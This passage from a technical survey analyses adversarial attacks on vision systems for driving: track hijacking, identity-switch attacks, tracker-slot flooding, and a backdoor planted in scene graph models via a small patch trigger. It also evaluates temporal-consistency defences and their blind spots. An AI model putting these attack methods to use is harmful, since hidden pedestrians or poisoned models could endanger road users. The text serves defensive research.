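Attacking one frame is often not enough to move a track off its object. Suppose a pedestrian stands still in a box 40 pixels wide, and the tracker gives full weight to each new box and requires an IoU of at least 0.3 for a match. A false box 10 pixels to the side has an IoU of 30/50 = 0.6 with the old one, so the tracker accepts it and infers a speed of 10 pixels per frame. In the next frame, it predicts a box 20 pixels from her true position. If she is detected there, the IoU is 20/60 = 0.33 and the track returns to her. If the attack hides her for one more frame, the gap grows to 30 pixels, the IoU falls to 10/70 = 0.14, and the track is lost. A real Kalman filter gives the new box only partial weight, so the track usually drifts more slowly.

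Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 driving clips, which they chose from 100 random clips because they suited the attack. In ten, they tried to move a parked car's track into the road, and in the other ten, they tried to move the track of a car ahead out of the way. The attack took two to three frames on average to succeed. With three attacked frames, the success rate was nearly 100%, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the object. With one attacked frame, the track-moving attack succeeded 30% or 50% of the time, depending on how the filter was set.

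These figures are counts of frames in which the object detector was fooled, so a patch that works only some of the time would take longer. The experiments were also purely digital and used YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018.

Jia and colleagues tested only vehicles, but the mechanism is the same for the pedestrian in the street example. Suppose the scene graph is built from tracks, including tracks with no current detection, and an attacker pushes her track towards the pavement over three frames.

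| Stage | Duration | Nodes | Pedestrians in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | – | 5 | The real one, on the crossing |
| Attack, then wait for a new track | about 0.3 s | 5 | A false one, drifting towards the pavement |
| Old and new tracks both alive | about 1.7 s | 6 | The real one and the false one |
| Old track expired | – | 5 | The real one, with a new identity |

In the second stage, the attack has deleted one node and inserted another. The false pedestrian has the real one's track but not her location, so the two are different nodes. The real pedestrian's three edges are gone, and a program that checks whether anyone is on the crossing gets the wrong answer. The graph still has five nodes, so counting objects would not reveal the change.

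### Identity switches

In the last stage, the graph for a single frame looks the same as it did before the attack, but the pedestrian now has a different track, an error called an identity switch. A tracklet-level graph would contain two people, one who walked off the crossing and another who suddenly appeared on it, and neither would have the real pedestrian's full history.

In *F&F Attack*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) tried to cause such identity switches for everyone in the picture at once. Their attack hides each real detection and surrounds it with four false ones. One of the four continues the old track, and the others start new tracks. When the person is detected again, any of the four tracks could be matched to her. If each were equally likely, her identity would change 75% of the time.

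They compared it with three other attacks on MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos. The percentages are the share of people whose identity had changed right after the attack.

| Tracker | Attacked frames | F&F | Hijacking | Dense false boxes (Daedalus) | Hiding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterTrack | 1 | 74% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| ByteTrack | 3 | 85% | 68% | 51% | 3% |
| SORT | 3 | 78% | 68% | 8% | 4% |

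Hijacking was less effective here than in the original experiments, probably because it had to shift many people at once, each in a different direction. It was least effective on CenterTrack, which has no Kalman filter to exploit. Hiding people for one to three frames had almost no effect, as expected, because the trackers are built to bridge short gaps in detection.

Zhou and colleagues needed full access to the object detector but not to the tracker, though the tracker's settings mattered a lot. With smaller false boxes, the success rate rose to 94% on ByteTrack but fell to 19% on SORT, which requires more overlap to accept a match. An attacker who doesn't know which tracker is running therefore has to compromise on box size. *BankTweak* claims that changing such distance settings easily defeats the earlier attacks. Its own attack leaves the boxes in place and causes an identity switch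 by altering the stored appearance features that some trackers use for matching. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, consider this attack impractical because the attacker must already be inside the perception software.

Bouzidi and colleagues studied a newer kind of tracker, in which a neural network carries a limited number of track slots from frame to frame. False tracks that fill the slots leave no room for real ones, so here too insertions cause deletions. On MOT17, their flooding attack lowered the HOTA score, which rates out of 100 how well a tracker finds objects and keeps their identities, from 58 to 37 for the tracker CO-MOT.

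The paper introducing the new attack argues that older attacks are ineffective against these trackers, but its results only partly support this. On a more crowded dataset, hijacking lowered the tracker MOTRv2's score only from 59.6 to 58.3. Daedalus, also an older attack, lowered it to 29.3, about the same as the new attack's 29.6.

In one example, a single attacked frame made the tracker MeMOTR drop every track, real and false, and it began to form new ones only about 15 frames later. Computing the change took around three seconds per frame on an RTX 3090 graphics card, far too slow for live video. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated physical attacks, in which sound blurs the camera's image or electromagnetic interference adds coloured stripes. They used these attacks to corrupt the tracker's memory of real objects, but did not test whether the same signals could fill its slots with false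 ones.

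## Attacks on the scene graph generator and their effect downstream

The attacks described so far change the graph indirectly, by fooling an object detector or a tracker or by editing the video. Two studies attack the scene graph generator itself. Zhao and colleagues (2024) alter an image so that a trained model produces relations the attacker has chosen, and Chang and colleagues tamper with the model during training. Both studies used only still images, so neither shows what happens when the graph must stay consistent across a video.

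### Steering the graph towards chosen triplets

According to Chang and colleagues, the attacker in the earlier study chooses a set of triplets and perturbs the input to push the model's predictions towards them. This is more ambitious than hiding a pedestrian, because the attacker decides what the graph should contain as well as what to remove from it.

Zhao and colleagues attacked two standard tasks. In scene graph detection, the model predicts the boxes, object classes and predicates from the image alone. In scene graph classification, it is also given the boxes and predicts only the classes and predicates. An attack on scene graph detection can therefore make boxes appear or vanish, which inserts or deletes nodes. In scene graph classification the boxes are fixed, so an attacker can change only labels, which is a feature-level change, or predicates, which changes the edges.

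Fixed boxes also restrict which graphs the attacker can target. If the target for the street scene with five boxes includes "dog, on, crossing", one of the boxes has to be labeled as the dog in every triplet it belongs to. If the attacker picks the pedestrian's box but leaves "pedestrian, in front of, car" in the target, the target is inconsistent and no output of the model can match it. Zhao and colleagues relabel the boxes to make the target graph consistent.

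Real systems have to find their own boxes, so success at scene graph detection is the more relevant result for a deployed camera.

### A backdoor that changes one kind of relation

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a particular signal, called the trigger. Chang and colleagues, who are due to present their study in November 2026, assume that the attacker fine-tunes a generator and distributes it, and that others build it into their products. The attacker has no access to those products but must get the trigger into the images they process.

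Their backdoor affects only relations whose object belongs to a chosen category. In the main experiment, the category is "car" and the attacker wants the predicate "in front of". In the street scene, a successful attack would change "cyclist, beside, car" to "cyclist, in front of, car". It would not change "car, stopped at, traffic light", because the car is the subject. A check that counts objects or follows their tracks would not detect the attack.

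The trigger is a small green patch near the bottom left corner of the image. It can be far from the car, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the car will be. Only 530 training images, or 0.7% of the training set, contained the patch and the false relations.

Ordinary training on those images had a success rate of only 0.4% on the main model. One reason is that a generator ranks the triplets for the whole image in a single list, so a false relation has to outrank many true ones to be noticed. When Chang and colleagues added a training objective that pushed the false relation up the list, success rose to 53.6%, but the model also produced the false relation in 14.5% of cases without the trigger. A second objective, which trained the model to tell triggered images from clean ones, removed that side effect.

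The table shows the full method's results on Visual Genome, a collection of about 109,000 annotated photographs. All figures are based on the 100 highest-ranked triplets per image, and the models had to find the objects themselves.

| Model | Attack success | False activation | Recall on clean images, before → after the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, open-vocabulary | 59.0% | 0.0% | 19.1 → 18.8 |
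| OvSGTR, closed-set | 43.3% | 0.0% | 39.4 → 37.1 |
| RelationFormer | 48.5% | 4.7% | 29.0 → 27.9 |

The open-vocabulary model can predict predicates absent from its training data, while the closed-set models are limited to a fixed list. Attack success is the share of targeted relations that are given the attacker's predicate when the trigger is present. False activation is the same share when the trigger is absent.

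Someone who downloads the open-vocabulary model and tests it on ordinary images would find it very hard to notice that recall had dropped from 19.1% to 18.8%. Checking relations with cars separately wouldn't help much, since recall on those fell only from 7.1% to 6.8%. By contrast, when the trigger is present, the model predicts the false relation almost nine times as often as it predicts the true one on clean images.

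The attack's success rate depends on how many of the top-ranked triplets a program reads, falling from 59.0% for the top 100 to 46.7% for the top 50 and 27.1% for the top 20. An attack counts as successful if the false relation is in the list, even if the true one is still there. The false relation would replace the true one in a system that keeps one predicate per object pair, but the graph could contain both if the system keeps several.

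The trigger's appearance matters little. After subtracting false activations, success on the open-vocabulary model was 59.0% for patches half or twice the standard width, 50.4% for a black patch, 54.3% for a semi-transparent text watermark, and 54.8% for a patch in a random corner. The attack also worked with a much less plausible predicate, "lying on", with 58.4% success. In one example, the backdoor also affected a relation with a bus, although the attacker had chosen only cars.

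A patch fixed to a wall or a lens would stay in view. It would presumably produce the same false relation in each frame, so the error would look stable rather than sudden. Nobody has tested this on video.

### How a patch in the corner affects a distant car

A generator judges a relation mainly from the pixels of the two objects, so it is not obvious how a patch elsewhere in the image can change the result. Chang and colleagues suspected the part of the model that summarises the whole scene. In the models they tested, the representation of a relation between a subject s and an object o has three parts:

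r(s,o) = h_s ‖ h_o ‖ h_r

Here h_s and h_o describe the two objects, h_r carries context from the whole image, and ‖ combines them. To find out which part carries the attack, Chang and colleagues ran each image with and without the trigger. Then, in the triggered version, they replaced only h_r with its value from the clean version.

The attack's success, net of false activations, dropped from 59.0% to 0 in the open-vocabulary OvSGTR, from 43.3% to 0 in the closed-set version, and from 43.8% to 1.0% in RelationFormer. The paper reports these as reductions of 100% for OvSGTR and 97% for RelationFormer. Recall on the other relations stayed about the same or improved slightly. The attention patterns also fit this explanation. In the open-vocabulary model, the share of the context query's attention that fell on the patch rose from 0.17% before the backdoor to 7.7% after it.

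This is strong evidence about the mechanism, but it isn't yet a defence, because the repair needs a copy of the same image without the trigger. A defender who had that copy would not need the repair. With a fixed camera, a defender might approximate the copy by using the context from an earlier frame, recorded before the patch appeared. That would fail if the patch had been there from the start, and it could also hide real changes in the scene.

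Cutting the global context pathway off from the trigger during training gave mixed results. The attack almost stopped working on the open-vocabulary OvSGTR, but the model also became much worse at its ordinary task. The closed-set version also lost accuracy, but the attack still worked. RelationFormer kept both its accuracy and its backdoor, which evidently worked through another route. A generator without this pathway might therefore be harder to attack in this way, but the experiments don't show that it would be safe.

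### When one wrong graph feeds the next

In a still image, a false or missing relation affects one graph, but a video generator that takes its own previous output as input can carry the mistake into later graphs. The clearest case is SceneGraphVLM, whose score on video nearly halves when it uses its own previous graph instead of the true one.

Makarov and colleagues tried to make the model less dependent on a correct history. In the first stage of training, the prompt could contain the true previous graph. In the second, they corrupted the previous graphs and used reinforcement learning. The score with self-generated graphs rose from 0.306 to 0.365, while the score with true graphs barely rose, from 0.672 to 0.688. The gap between the two scores narrowed only from 0.366 to 0.323.

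The corrupted graphs probably contributed little even to that improvement. A simpler version of the second stage, without the rewards for precision and the penalties for unsupported objects and relations, reached 0.329. If that version also trained on corrupted graphs, the corruption accounts for at most 0.023 of the 0.059 total gain. About half of the gain came from adding the penalties.

Nobody has measured how long a deletion would last in such a system, but a simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose an attacker removes the pedestrian from one frame and then stops. In each later frame, she appears in the image but not in the previous graph, and the generator restores her with probability q. On average, she is then missing from another (1 − q)/q graphs. If q is 0.5, that is one extra graph. If q is 0.1, it is nine, or about ten seconds at the generator's speed of roughly one graph per second.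 The tracker settings discussed earlier limit how long a lost track survives, but this model sets no limit on how long the omission can last.

The effect of an inserted object may fade faster than that of a deleted one. The penalties train the model to leave out anything the image doesn't support, which should help it drop a false pedestrian once the false evidence is gone but make it less likely to restore a real one. On clean video with self-generated graphs, 57.4% of the objects it reported were correct, which is more than the share of real objects it found, so it already tends to leave objects out. The prediction that insertions fade faster is a guess based on the model's ordinary errors.

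The test frames also limit what the scores show about how long a mistake lasts. Makarov and colleagues selected 3,641 of 22,604 test frames, dropping near-duplicates, and then removed those without annotated relations. In live video the model would see many more nearly identical frames, and in each one it could either recover the pedestrian or copy the mistake.

### Driving with a damaged graph

A wrong graph matters in practice only if it changes what another program does. In *GraphPilot*, Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada (2025) gave scene graphs to driving systems built on language models, adding each graph as text to the navigation instruction. The systems drove in the CARLA simulator. The graphs came from the simulator's record of where everything was, so they were correct until the researchers damaged them.

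At increasing levels of damage, Schmidt and colleagues dropped 20% to 60% of the scene graph's nodes and edges and corrupted 10% to 30% of its labels. They ran this test only on LMDrive, which also receives camera images and LiDAR data. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction.

| Damage to the graph | Driving score, graphs only at test time | Driving score, graphs in training and at test time |
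|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 46.9 |
| Light | 42.4 | 47.1 |
| Medium | 42.4 | 46.1 |
| Heavy | 41.4 | 47.3 |

Without training on graphs, LMDrive got somewhat worse as damage to the graphs increased. Under heavy damage it scored 41.4, slightly below the 42.9 of the original system with no graph, though a difference that small could be chance. The version trained on graphs scored about the same at every level of damage. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that training on graphs makes the model less sensitive to moderate errors in them.

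Their other results suggest a simpler explanation. After training on graphs, LMDrive scored 48.0 on average when it drove without one, compared with 46.9 when it had an intact graph. If removing the whole graph does no harm, removing 60% of it shouldn't either. The system may have learned about relations from the graphs during training and then mostly relied on its camera and LiDAR.

The heavy setting may have removed nearly the whole graph. A relation survives only if its subject, its object and the edge between them all survive. If each is dropped independently with a probability of 60%, the relation has a 0.4³, or 6.4%, chance of surviving. With a drop probability of 20%, the chance is 0.8³, or 51%.

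Schmidt and colleagues recommend using graphs only in training, partly because a system that doesn't use a graph on the road can't be misled by a faulty one. This stops attackers from editing the graph while the car is driving, but it doesn't protect the camera images, and it makes the training graphs a more attractive target.

### Random loss and chosen deletion

Even if LMDrive does use its graph, surviving random damage doesn't show that it would survive an attack. The driving score is an average over whole routes, and on most stretches no single object decides what the car should do. Suppose one pedestrian matters in 1% of frames. Dropping each node at random with a probability of 20% would remove her from about a fifth of those frames, or 0.2% of the total, while an attacker can target those frames and remove her from all of them.

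Random gaps are also short when the damage is light. If the test draws losses independently for each frame, a node that goes missing 20% of the time will be absent from ten frames in a row about once in ten million tries. At 60% this happens about 0.6% of the time, but by then most of the other objects and relations are disappearing too, and a planner could learn to ignore such a sparse and unstable graph. When an attacker deletes a chosen object, the car, the cyclist and the traffic light remain with their relations, so there is no obvious sign that the graph is unreliable.

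In the driving test, objects missing from the graph still appeared in the camera and LiDAR data. If an attacker edits a pedestrian out of the video, the pedestrian is missing from both the camera image and the graph, and appears only in the LiDAR data.

The benchmark is also poorly suited to measuring harm to pedestrians. The original LMDrive had a pedestrian collision rate of 0.08, compared with 2.83 for vehicles, so an attack that raised the pedestrian rate several times over might barely change the overall score. The test also never added an object to the graph, so its results don't apply to insertion attacks. Because it mixed missing nodes with wrong labels, it can't show which does more damage.

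Tests that damage the image instead of the graph have the same basic limit, because the damage isn't targeted. *HiKER-SGG* (2024) introduced a benchmark for generating scene graphs from images degraded by weather and similar disturbances. Fog may hide a pedestrian, but it isn't placed to hide the one whose absence would change a decision. *LOGICDEF* (Yang, Kerce and Fekri, 2022) instead uses scene graphs to defend against adversarial examples.

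A more informative experiment would delete one decisive object from both the graph and the camera image in every frame, then count the resulting collisions. BEVDriver, another system in the *GraphPilot* study, would be a better subject than LMDrive. After the same kind of training, it drove slightly better on average with a graph than without one (by 0.8 or 2.3 points, depending on the prompt), so it probably uses the graph's contents more than LMDrive does.

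## Checking whether neighbouring frames agree

A street scene hardly changes between one video frame and the next. A pedestrian on a crossing should be in nearly the same place a tenth of a second later. The simplest temporal check therefore uses earlier frames to predict the model's output for the current frame, measures the distance D between the prediction and the actual output, and raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold θ.

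The attacks such a check can detect depend on how it makes the prediction and measures the distance. If the distance ignores class labels, the check can't detect a car relabelled as a bus. If the attacker has already altered the earlier frames, the prediction may match the attacked frame. The checks below compare camera images or the outputs of object detectors and similar models, and none of them compares scene graphs.

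### Rebuilding the current frame from earlier ones

To detect attacks, *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) predicts the current frame's pixels from an earlier frame. It first estimates the optical flow from the earlier frame to the current one, which is a displacement for every pixel. It then adds a little random noise to these displacements and moves the earlier frame's pixels along them. The resulting pseudo-frame shows roughly what the current frame should look like after ordinary motion. AdvIT runs the protected model on both the pseudo-frame and the real frame and compares the outputs. It can repeat this with several earlier frames.

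The method suits digital perturbations tuned to the exact pixels of one frame, because the pseudo-frame doesn't contain the current frame's perturbation. If the earlier frame has its own perturbation, the warping and noise will probably make it ineffective.

For object detectors, Xiao and colleagues compare boxes. If p_1, ..., p_M are the boxes in the pseudo-frame and b_1, b_2, ... those in the current frame, the consistency score is

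c = (1/M) Σ_j max_i IoU(p_j, b_i)

The check pairs each pseudo-frame box with the current box that overlaps it most, regardless of class, and raises an alarm if the average overlap, c, is low. In the street scene with five objects, c would be 1 on clean video if the flow were perfect. Deleting the pedestrian leaves one pseudo-frame box without a match, so c drops to about 0.8. Inserting a second pedestrian leaves c at 1 because the average covers only the pseudo-frame's boxes, which all still have matches. Relabelling the car also leaves c at 1 because the matching ignores class.

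So the score as described responds to deletions but not to insertions or label changes. However, the accompanying pseudocode mixes up the indices of the two lists, so the actual program may have treated insertions differently. Deletions are also harder to detect when there are many objects. With 20 objects, deleting one lowers c only to 0.95, and errors in the flow could easily lower it as much on clean video.

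Xiao and colleagues report detecting more than 95% of attacked frames across four tasks (segmentation, pose estimation, object detection and action recognition). The next table gives the ROC-AUC for object detection by the largest change the attacker could make to a pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Earlier frames used | Limit 2 | Limit 16 | Limit 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.883 | 0.835 |
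| 3 | 0.998 | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.952 |

Stronger perturbations were harder to detect, perhaps because they survive the warping better or distort the flow estimate. Using more of the earlier frames recovered most of the lost detection performance. The ROC-AUC figures can't be converted into false alarms per hour, because they summarise performance across all thresholds and a working system has to use one. Each check took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, so only the fastest versions could keep up with a camera at 30 frames a second.

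Xiao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who looks for a perturbation that fools the model on both the current frame and the pseudo-frames, averaging over 30 random draws of the flow noise. The detection rate stayed almost the same. But this attacker optimised only the perturbation to the current frame, which can affect a pseudo-frame only through the flow estimate. An intruder in the video stream, like the one at the South Carolina intersection, could alter the earlier frames too.

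*Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (Koren, 2022) showed that an attacker can manipulate the flow estimate while keeping the flow elsewhere consistent, which makes the manipulation harder to spot. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) had applied a similar frame-to-frame check to video classifiers, which give a whole clip one label. *StyleFool* (2022) attacks such classifiers by changing the visual style of the entire clip before adding a perturbation, and its tests with AdvIT found that the perturbation had little effect on temporal consistency. Those tests didn't involve adding or removing objects, but they suggest that AdvIT would have difficulty detecting a change applied smoothly to every frame.

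### Comparing with half a second earlier

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a method that compares the current output of the object detector YOLOv5s with its output half a second earlier, without using optical flow. YOLOv5s proposes 25,200 candidate boxes per frame, and ADAV calculates the mean squared difference between the two full sets of outputs. This difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) between two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when one of the frames contained an adversarial patch.

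If both sets of values followed bell curves, a threshold of about 37.7 would flag 97.5% of attacked frames and 2.5% of clean ones, but the measured results were much worse.

| Patch scale | Attacked frames flagged | Flagged frames that were attacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 95% | 83% | 88% |
| Below 0.8 | 52% | 71% | 67% |

Mu doesn't give a false positive rate, but the three figures in each row imply that it is about 19%. At 30 frames a second, ADAV would flag almost six clean frames every second. The rate is this high partly because Mu chose the thresholds to get the best final object detection, and a false alarm at this stage does limited harm.

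The second stage looks for the cause of the disagreement. ADAV calculates how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the two outputs and adds up the contributions in windows of 20 by 20 pixels. Windows whose totals are far above the median for that image probably contain the patch, so ADAV paints them a neutral colour and runs the object detector again. A clean frame flagged by mistake may have no such windows, in which case ADAV leaves it unchanged.

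Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashboard-camera videos, each in a clean version and a version with a digitally added patch that drifts across the picture. The patch lowered mean average precision (mAP), which penalises missed and false objects and is 1 for perfect detection, from 0.46 to 0.22. ADAV raised it to 0.36, recovering a little over half of the loss, while the best competing defence reached 0.30. On clean video, ADAV lowered mAP by only 0.02. On a T4 graphics processor, it processed 56 clean frames a second but only 20 attacked ones, which is too slow for a camera recording 30 frames a second.

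These patches suppress most or all of the objects in view. An attack that removes only one pedestrian would change far fewer of the 25,200 candidate boxes, so the total difference might stay below the threshold.

### A trained check for driving systems

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to recognise attacks from two consecutive frames taken by three cameras, instead of choosing a distance by hand. One part relates the overlapping camera views, and another relates the two moments in time. The network doesn't need the driving system's internal results, so it also works with systems that turn camera images directly into steering and braking.

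AD² was tested in the CARLA simulator against blurred images, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and a digital insertion attack that fills the picture with ghost objects. It identified every attacked frame with no false alarms, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds. However, the test contained only 1,780 clean samples, so the result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.17%. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, that would be around 120 false alarms an hour.

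It is also doubtful how much of this success comes from comparing frames. AD² correctly labelled every pair in which both frames were clean and every pair in which both were attacked, even though the frames in an attacked pair may agree with each other just as well as those in a clean pair. The network presumably distinguished them by learning what the three perturbations look like. CyberDet, an older attack detector that Sahu and colleagues trained for comparison, already caught 99.3% of the ghost-object frames. They trained and tested AD² on the same three attacks and leave adaptive attackers to future work, so AD² may not recognise a cleanly removed pedestrian.

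### How long a disagreement has to last

Ordinary detection errors also make neighbouring frames disagree. Shankar (2021), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time*, found that natural changes between video frames cause problems for a wide variety of models. A check that reacts to every disagreement will therefore raise many false alarms. The usual remedy is to wait until a disagreement has lasted several frames before raising an alarm.

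Suppose a system follows 10 objects at 10 frames a second and misses each object in 5% of frames, independently of everything else. It can miss an object 360,000 times an hour, so chance alone satisfies a rule that requires n misses in a row 360,000 × 0.05ⁿ times an hour.

| Misses in a row | False alarms per hour | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 0.1 s |
| 2 | 900 | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 45 | 0.3 s |
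| 4 | 2.3 | 0.4 s |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.5 s |

Waiting for five misses before raising an alarm would limit false alarms to about one every nine hours. The wait takes half a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 7 metres.

These numbers are far too optimistic because real misses are not independent. If a van hides a pedestrian in one frame, it will almost certainly hide her in the next. If the overall miss rate stayed at 5% but the chance of another miss after the first were 80%, the system would have about 1,500 separate gaps of five frames or more every hour. Waiting longer helps much less than the table suggests, since each extra frame removes only a fifth of the remaining false alarms instead of 95%. The check could ignore gaps that a passing van explains, but then an attacker could time a deletion for the moment when a van passes.

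Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, propose taking the waiting time from the tracker. They argue that an attack should count only if it outlasts the tracker's limit for unmatched tracks.

Their check runs the object detector on each frame and on a copy with coarser colours, rather than comparing neighbouring frames directly. It assumes that adversarial perturbations are more fragile than real objects. The distance between the two results counts missing, extra and shifted boxes. A box with the wrong class counts as both missing and extra, so unlike AdvIT's score, this distance also responds to relabelling. Small boxes get less weight because they change most on clean images. This reduces false alarms, but it also makes a distant pedestrian one of the easiest objects to delete unnoticed.

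The check raises an alarm only if the distance is above the threshold in several frames in a row. With three frames, its accuracy rose from 72.05% to 85.37% against a standard white-box attack on YOLOv3, and from about 69% to about 74% against random noise and changes in brightness.

Li and Velipasalar chose three frames because the track-moving attack by Jia and colleagues needs about that many to succeed. This is far fewer than the 60 that the recommended tracker settings allow at 30 frames a second. The waiting time therefore has to depend on the attacker's goal. A check that waited for 60 frames would be early enough for an attack that only hides a pedestrian, but it would miss one that moves the pedestrian's track.

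For systems without a tracker, a rule that waits for even three consecutive disagreements may be too slow. Sahu and colleagues added ghost objects to only every eleventh frame, less than twice a second, so such a rule would never have raised an alarm. Yet the driving score of a system called Transfuser fell from 100 to 60, which in their scoring corresponds to one collision with another vehicle. The exact number means little, because the result comes from a single route and another system sometimes scored higher under attack than without one.

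*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Patches caused driving systems built on vision-language models to fail for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, and the paper concludes that requiring three to five frames to agree would not help. This is right for a filter that accepts whatever several frames agree on. It may not apply to an alarm that responds to lasting disagreement with earlier, clean frames, because a longer failure gives the alarm more time to react.

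A check that spans enough frames will detect any gap long enough to erase an existing track. An attacker can avoid this by starting before the system has seen the pedestrian, when no track exists yet.

### Attacks present from the first frame

If the roadside intruder removes a pedestrian from every frame, starting when she enters the picture, warping an earlier frame produces another empty crossing, so AdvIT finds no disagreement. It also misses a false road sign that has been in the video since the camera was switched on.

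AdvIT does better against perturbations computed separately for each frame. Xiao and colleagues tested it with attacked earlier frames. When the target was people, the ROC-AUC for object detection was between 0.97 and 1.00, hardly lower than with clean earlier frames. One would expect this if warping the earlier frames spoils their perturbations. Warping is less likely to spoil a printed patch, which has to work from many angles and distances. The broad, unchanging pattern used by Jacob and colleagues may also survive warping.

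ADAV assumes that the first half second of video is clean, or that another defence has cleaned it. If a patch is there from the start, the first outputs that ADAV stores for comparison are wrong. Later frames match them, so ADAV classifies those frames as clean and stores their wrong outputs too. The first alarm might come when the patch disappears and the real objects return. A milder form of this problem can happen even after a clean start. ADAV missed about half of the frames with small patches, and the output of each missed frame becomes a reference half a second later.

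Attackers have also begun to aim for consistency over time. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a clothing pattern that hides its wearer from cameras mounted high above the street. Its training objective rewards long unbroken runs of missed detections. In physical tests, the success rate was 74.8% against one version of YOLO. If successes were independent from frame to frame, 60 in a row would happen about once in 37 million attempts, so an attack like this can outlast a tracker only if its successes cluster. The wearer walks into view with the pattern already on, so the system may have no earlier detection to compare with. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) uses perturbations meant to change the decisions of vision-language models for driving without disturbing consistency in space or time.

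One way around the problem is to look for the patch itself. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) observed in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* that a patch concentrates the strongest responses of the network's first layer in one small area. These responses formed a single cluster in about 86% of patched images, while about 80% of clean images had more than three clusters. Their system covers the suspicious area and checks whether the predictions change. To save computation, it does this only in selected key frames and uses optical flow to track the patch through the frames in between. The system raised average mAP under attack from 0.03 to 0.66. It doesn't need earlier clean frames, so it should also work on the first frame, but it can't detect that a pedestrian has been painted out, because that leaves no patch.

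### Object detectors that combine several frames

A designer can also give the object detector several frames at once instead of adding a check, in the hope that earlier frames will correct an error in the latest. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) used white-box attacks to test a model that combines four frames. The figures are average precision for cars on two driving image datasets, where 100% is perfect.

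| Dataset | No attack | Patch covering about 1% of the image | Noise of up to 10 levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 74.82% | 13.62% | 2.08% |
| nuScenes | 73.20% | 6.20% | 0.15% |

The attacker doesn't have to alter all four frames. Noise added only to the oldest frame did the least damage, leaving average precision on KITTI at 58.46% even when Pavlitskaya and colleagues computed the noise for that frame alone. Altering only the current frame also did much less damage than altering the earlier frames too. The frames just before the current one mattered most. The history therefore offers some protection against an attack that lasts for a single frame, but adds to the damage once the attack has lasted longer.

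Pavlitskaya and colleagues first computed noise that made the model as wrong as possible, and the model reported objects that weren't there. To make real objects disappear, they had to set an empty scene as the target. Insertions seem to have been easier to produce for this model.

Training the model on attacked images helped considerably. On nuScenes, a model trained with patches kept 61.89% under a new patch, compared with 6.20% before, and did no worse on clean images. But the training protected only against patterns designed to work on any scene. Noise computed for one sequence still suppressed every detection, which is more of a concern when an intruder can edit the video as it arrives than when the attack is a printed patch. In 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that their clothing pattern also worked against Sparse4D-v3, a newer system that combines information over time in three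 dimensions.

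## Checking whether an object moves as its class should

Comparing two neighbouring frames can reveal a sudden change. A whole track also shows how an object moves, which depends on its class. Pedestrians are slower than cars, and stop signs don't move. If an attack makes the object detector label a car as a pedestrian, the car usually keeps moving like a car, so its track no longer matches its label.

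Changes in the size of the box also carry information about motion. For a camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, an object of height H at distance Z has a box of height

h = fH / Z

With a focal length of f = 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall has a box 85 pixels high at 20 metres and 170 pixels high at 10 metres. If she stands still while a car 20 metres away drives towards her at 10 metres a second, her box should double in height in one second. If it stays at 85 pixels, the supposed pedestrian must be moving in the same direction as the car and at the same speed, 36 kilometres an hour.

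A smooth track is weak evidence that an object is real unless the motion also fits the object's class, because false detections that jump around rarely match a tracker's predictions and so rarely form a track.

### Predicting the class from the track

Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), presented PercepGuard, an attack detector that predicts an object's class from its track. The input is a sequence of boxes b_1, ..., b_N, each consisting of four numbers: the two coordinates of the centre, the height and the width. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, keeps a running summary g of the track and updates it with each new box:

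g_i = R(b_i, g_{i−1})

A final layer converts the summary into a confidence score for each class. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the highest-scoring class differs from the object detector's class and the track has enough frames. The network receives no pixels, so the check doesn't depend on how the attacker fooled the object detector.

Man and colleagues trained the network on BDD100K, a collection of dashboard-camera videos, using five classes: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. Its accuracy levelled off after four or five frames, which they count as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered about 0.8 seconds of motion. A camera with a higher frame rate would record much less movement in five frames, so the network might need more frames.

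The network predicted the right class for 95% of clean tracks, which gives a false positive rate of 5% per object. The dataset contains about 130,000 objects in 1,600 videos of 40 seconds each, or about 81 per video. At that rate for every object, PercepGuard would raise about four false alarms per video, or one every ten seconds.

### Adding the vehicle's own speed

In the main tests of PercepGuard, an adversarial patch made the object detector YOLOv3 report a car as a person. PercepGuard flagged at least 99.6% of these attacks when the attacker did not try to evade it. Adaptive attackers, who knew PercepGuard's parameters, also tried to make the car's bounding boxes resemble a person's. They lowered the detection rate to 85.67% with the largest patch, which measured 60 by 60 pixels in a 416 by 416 image.

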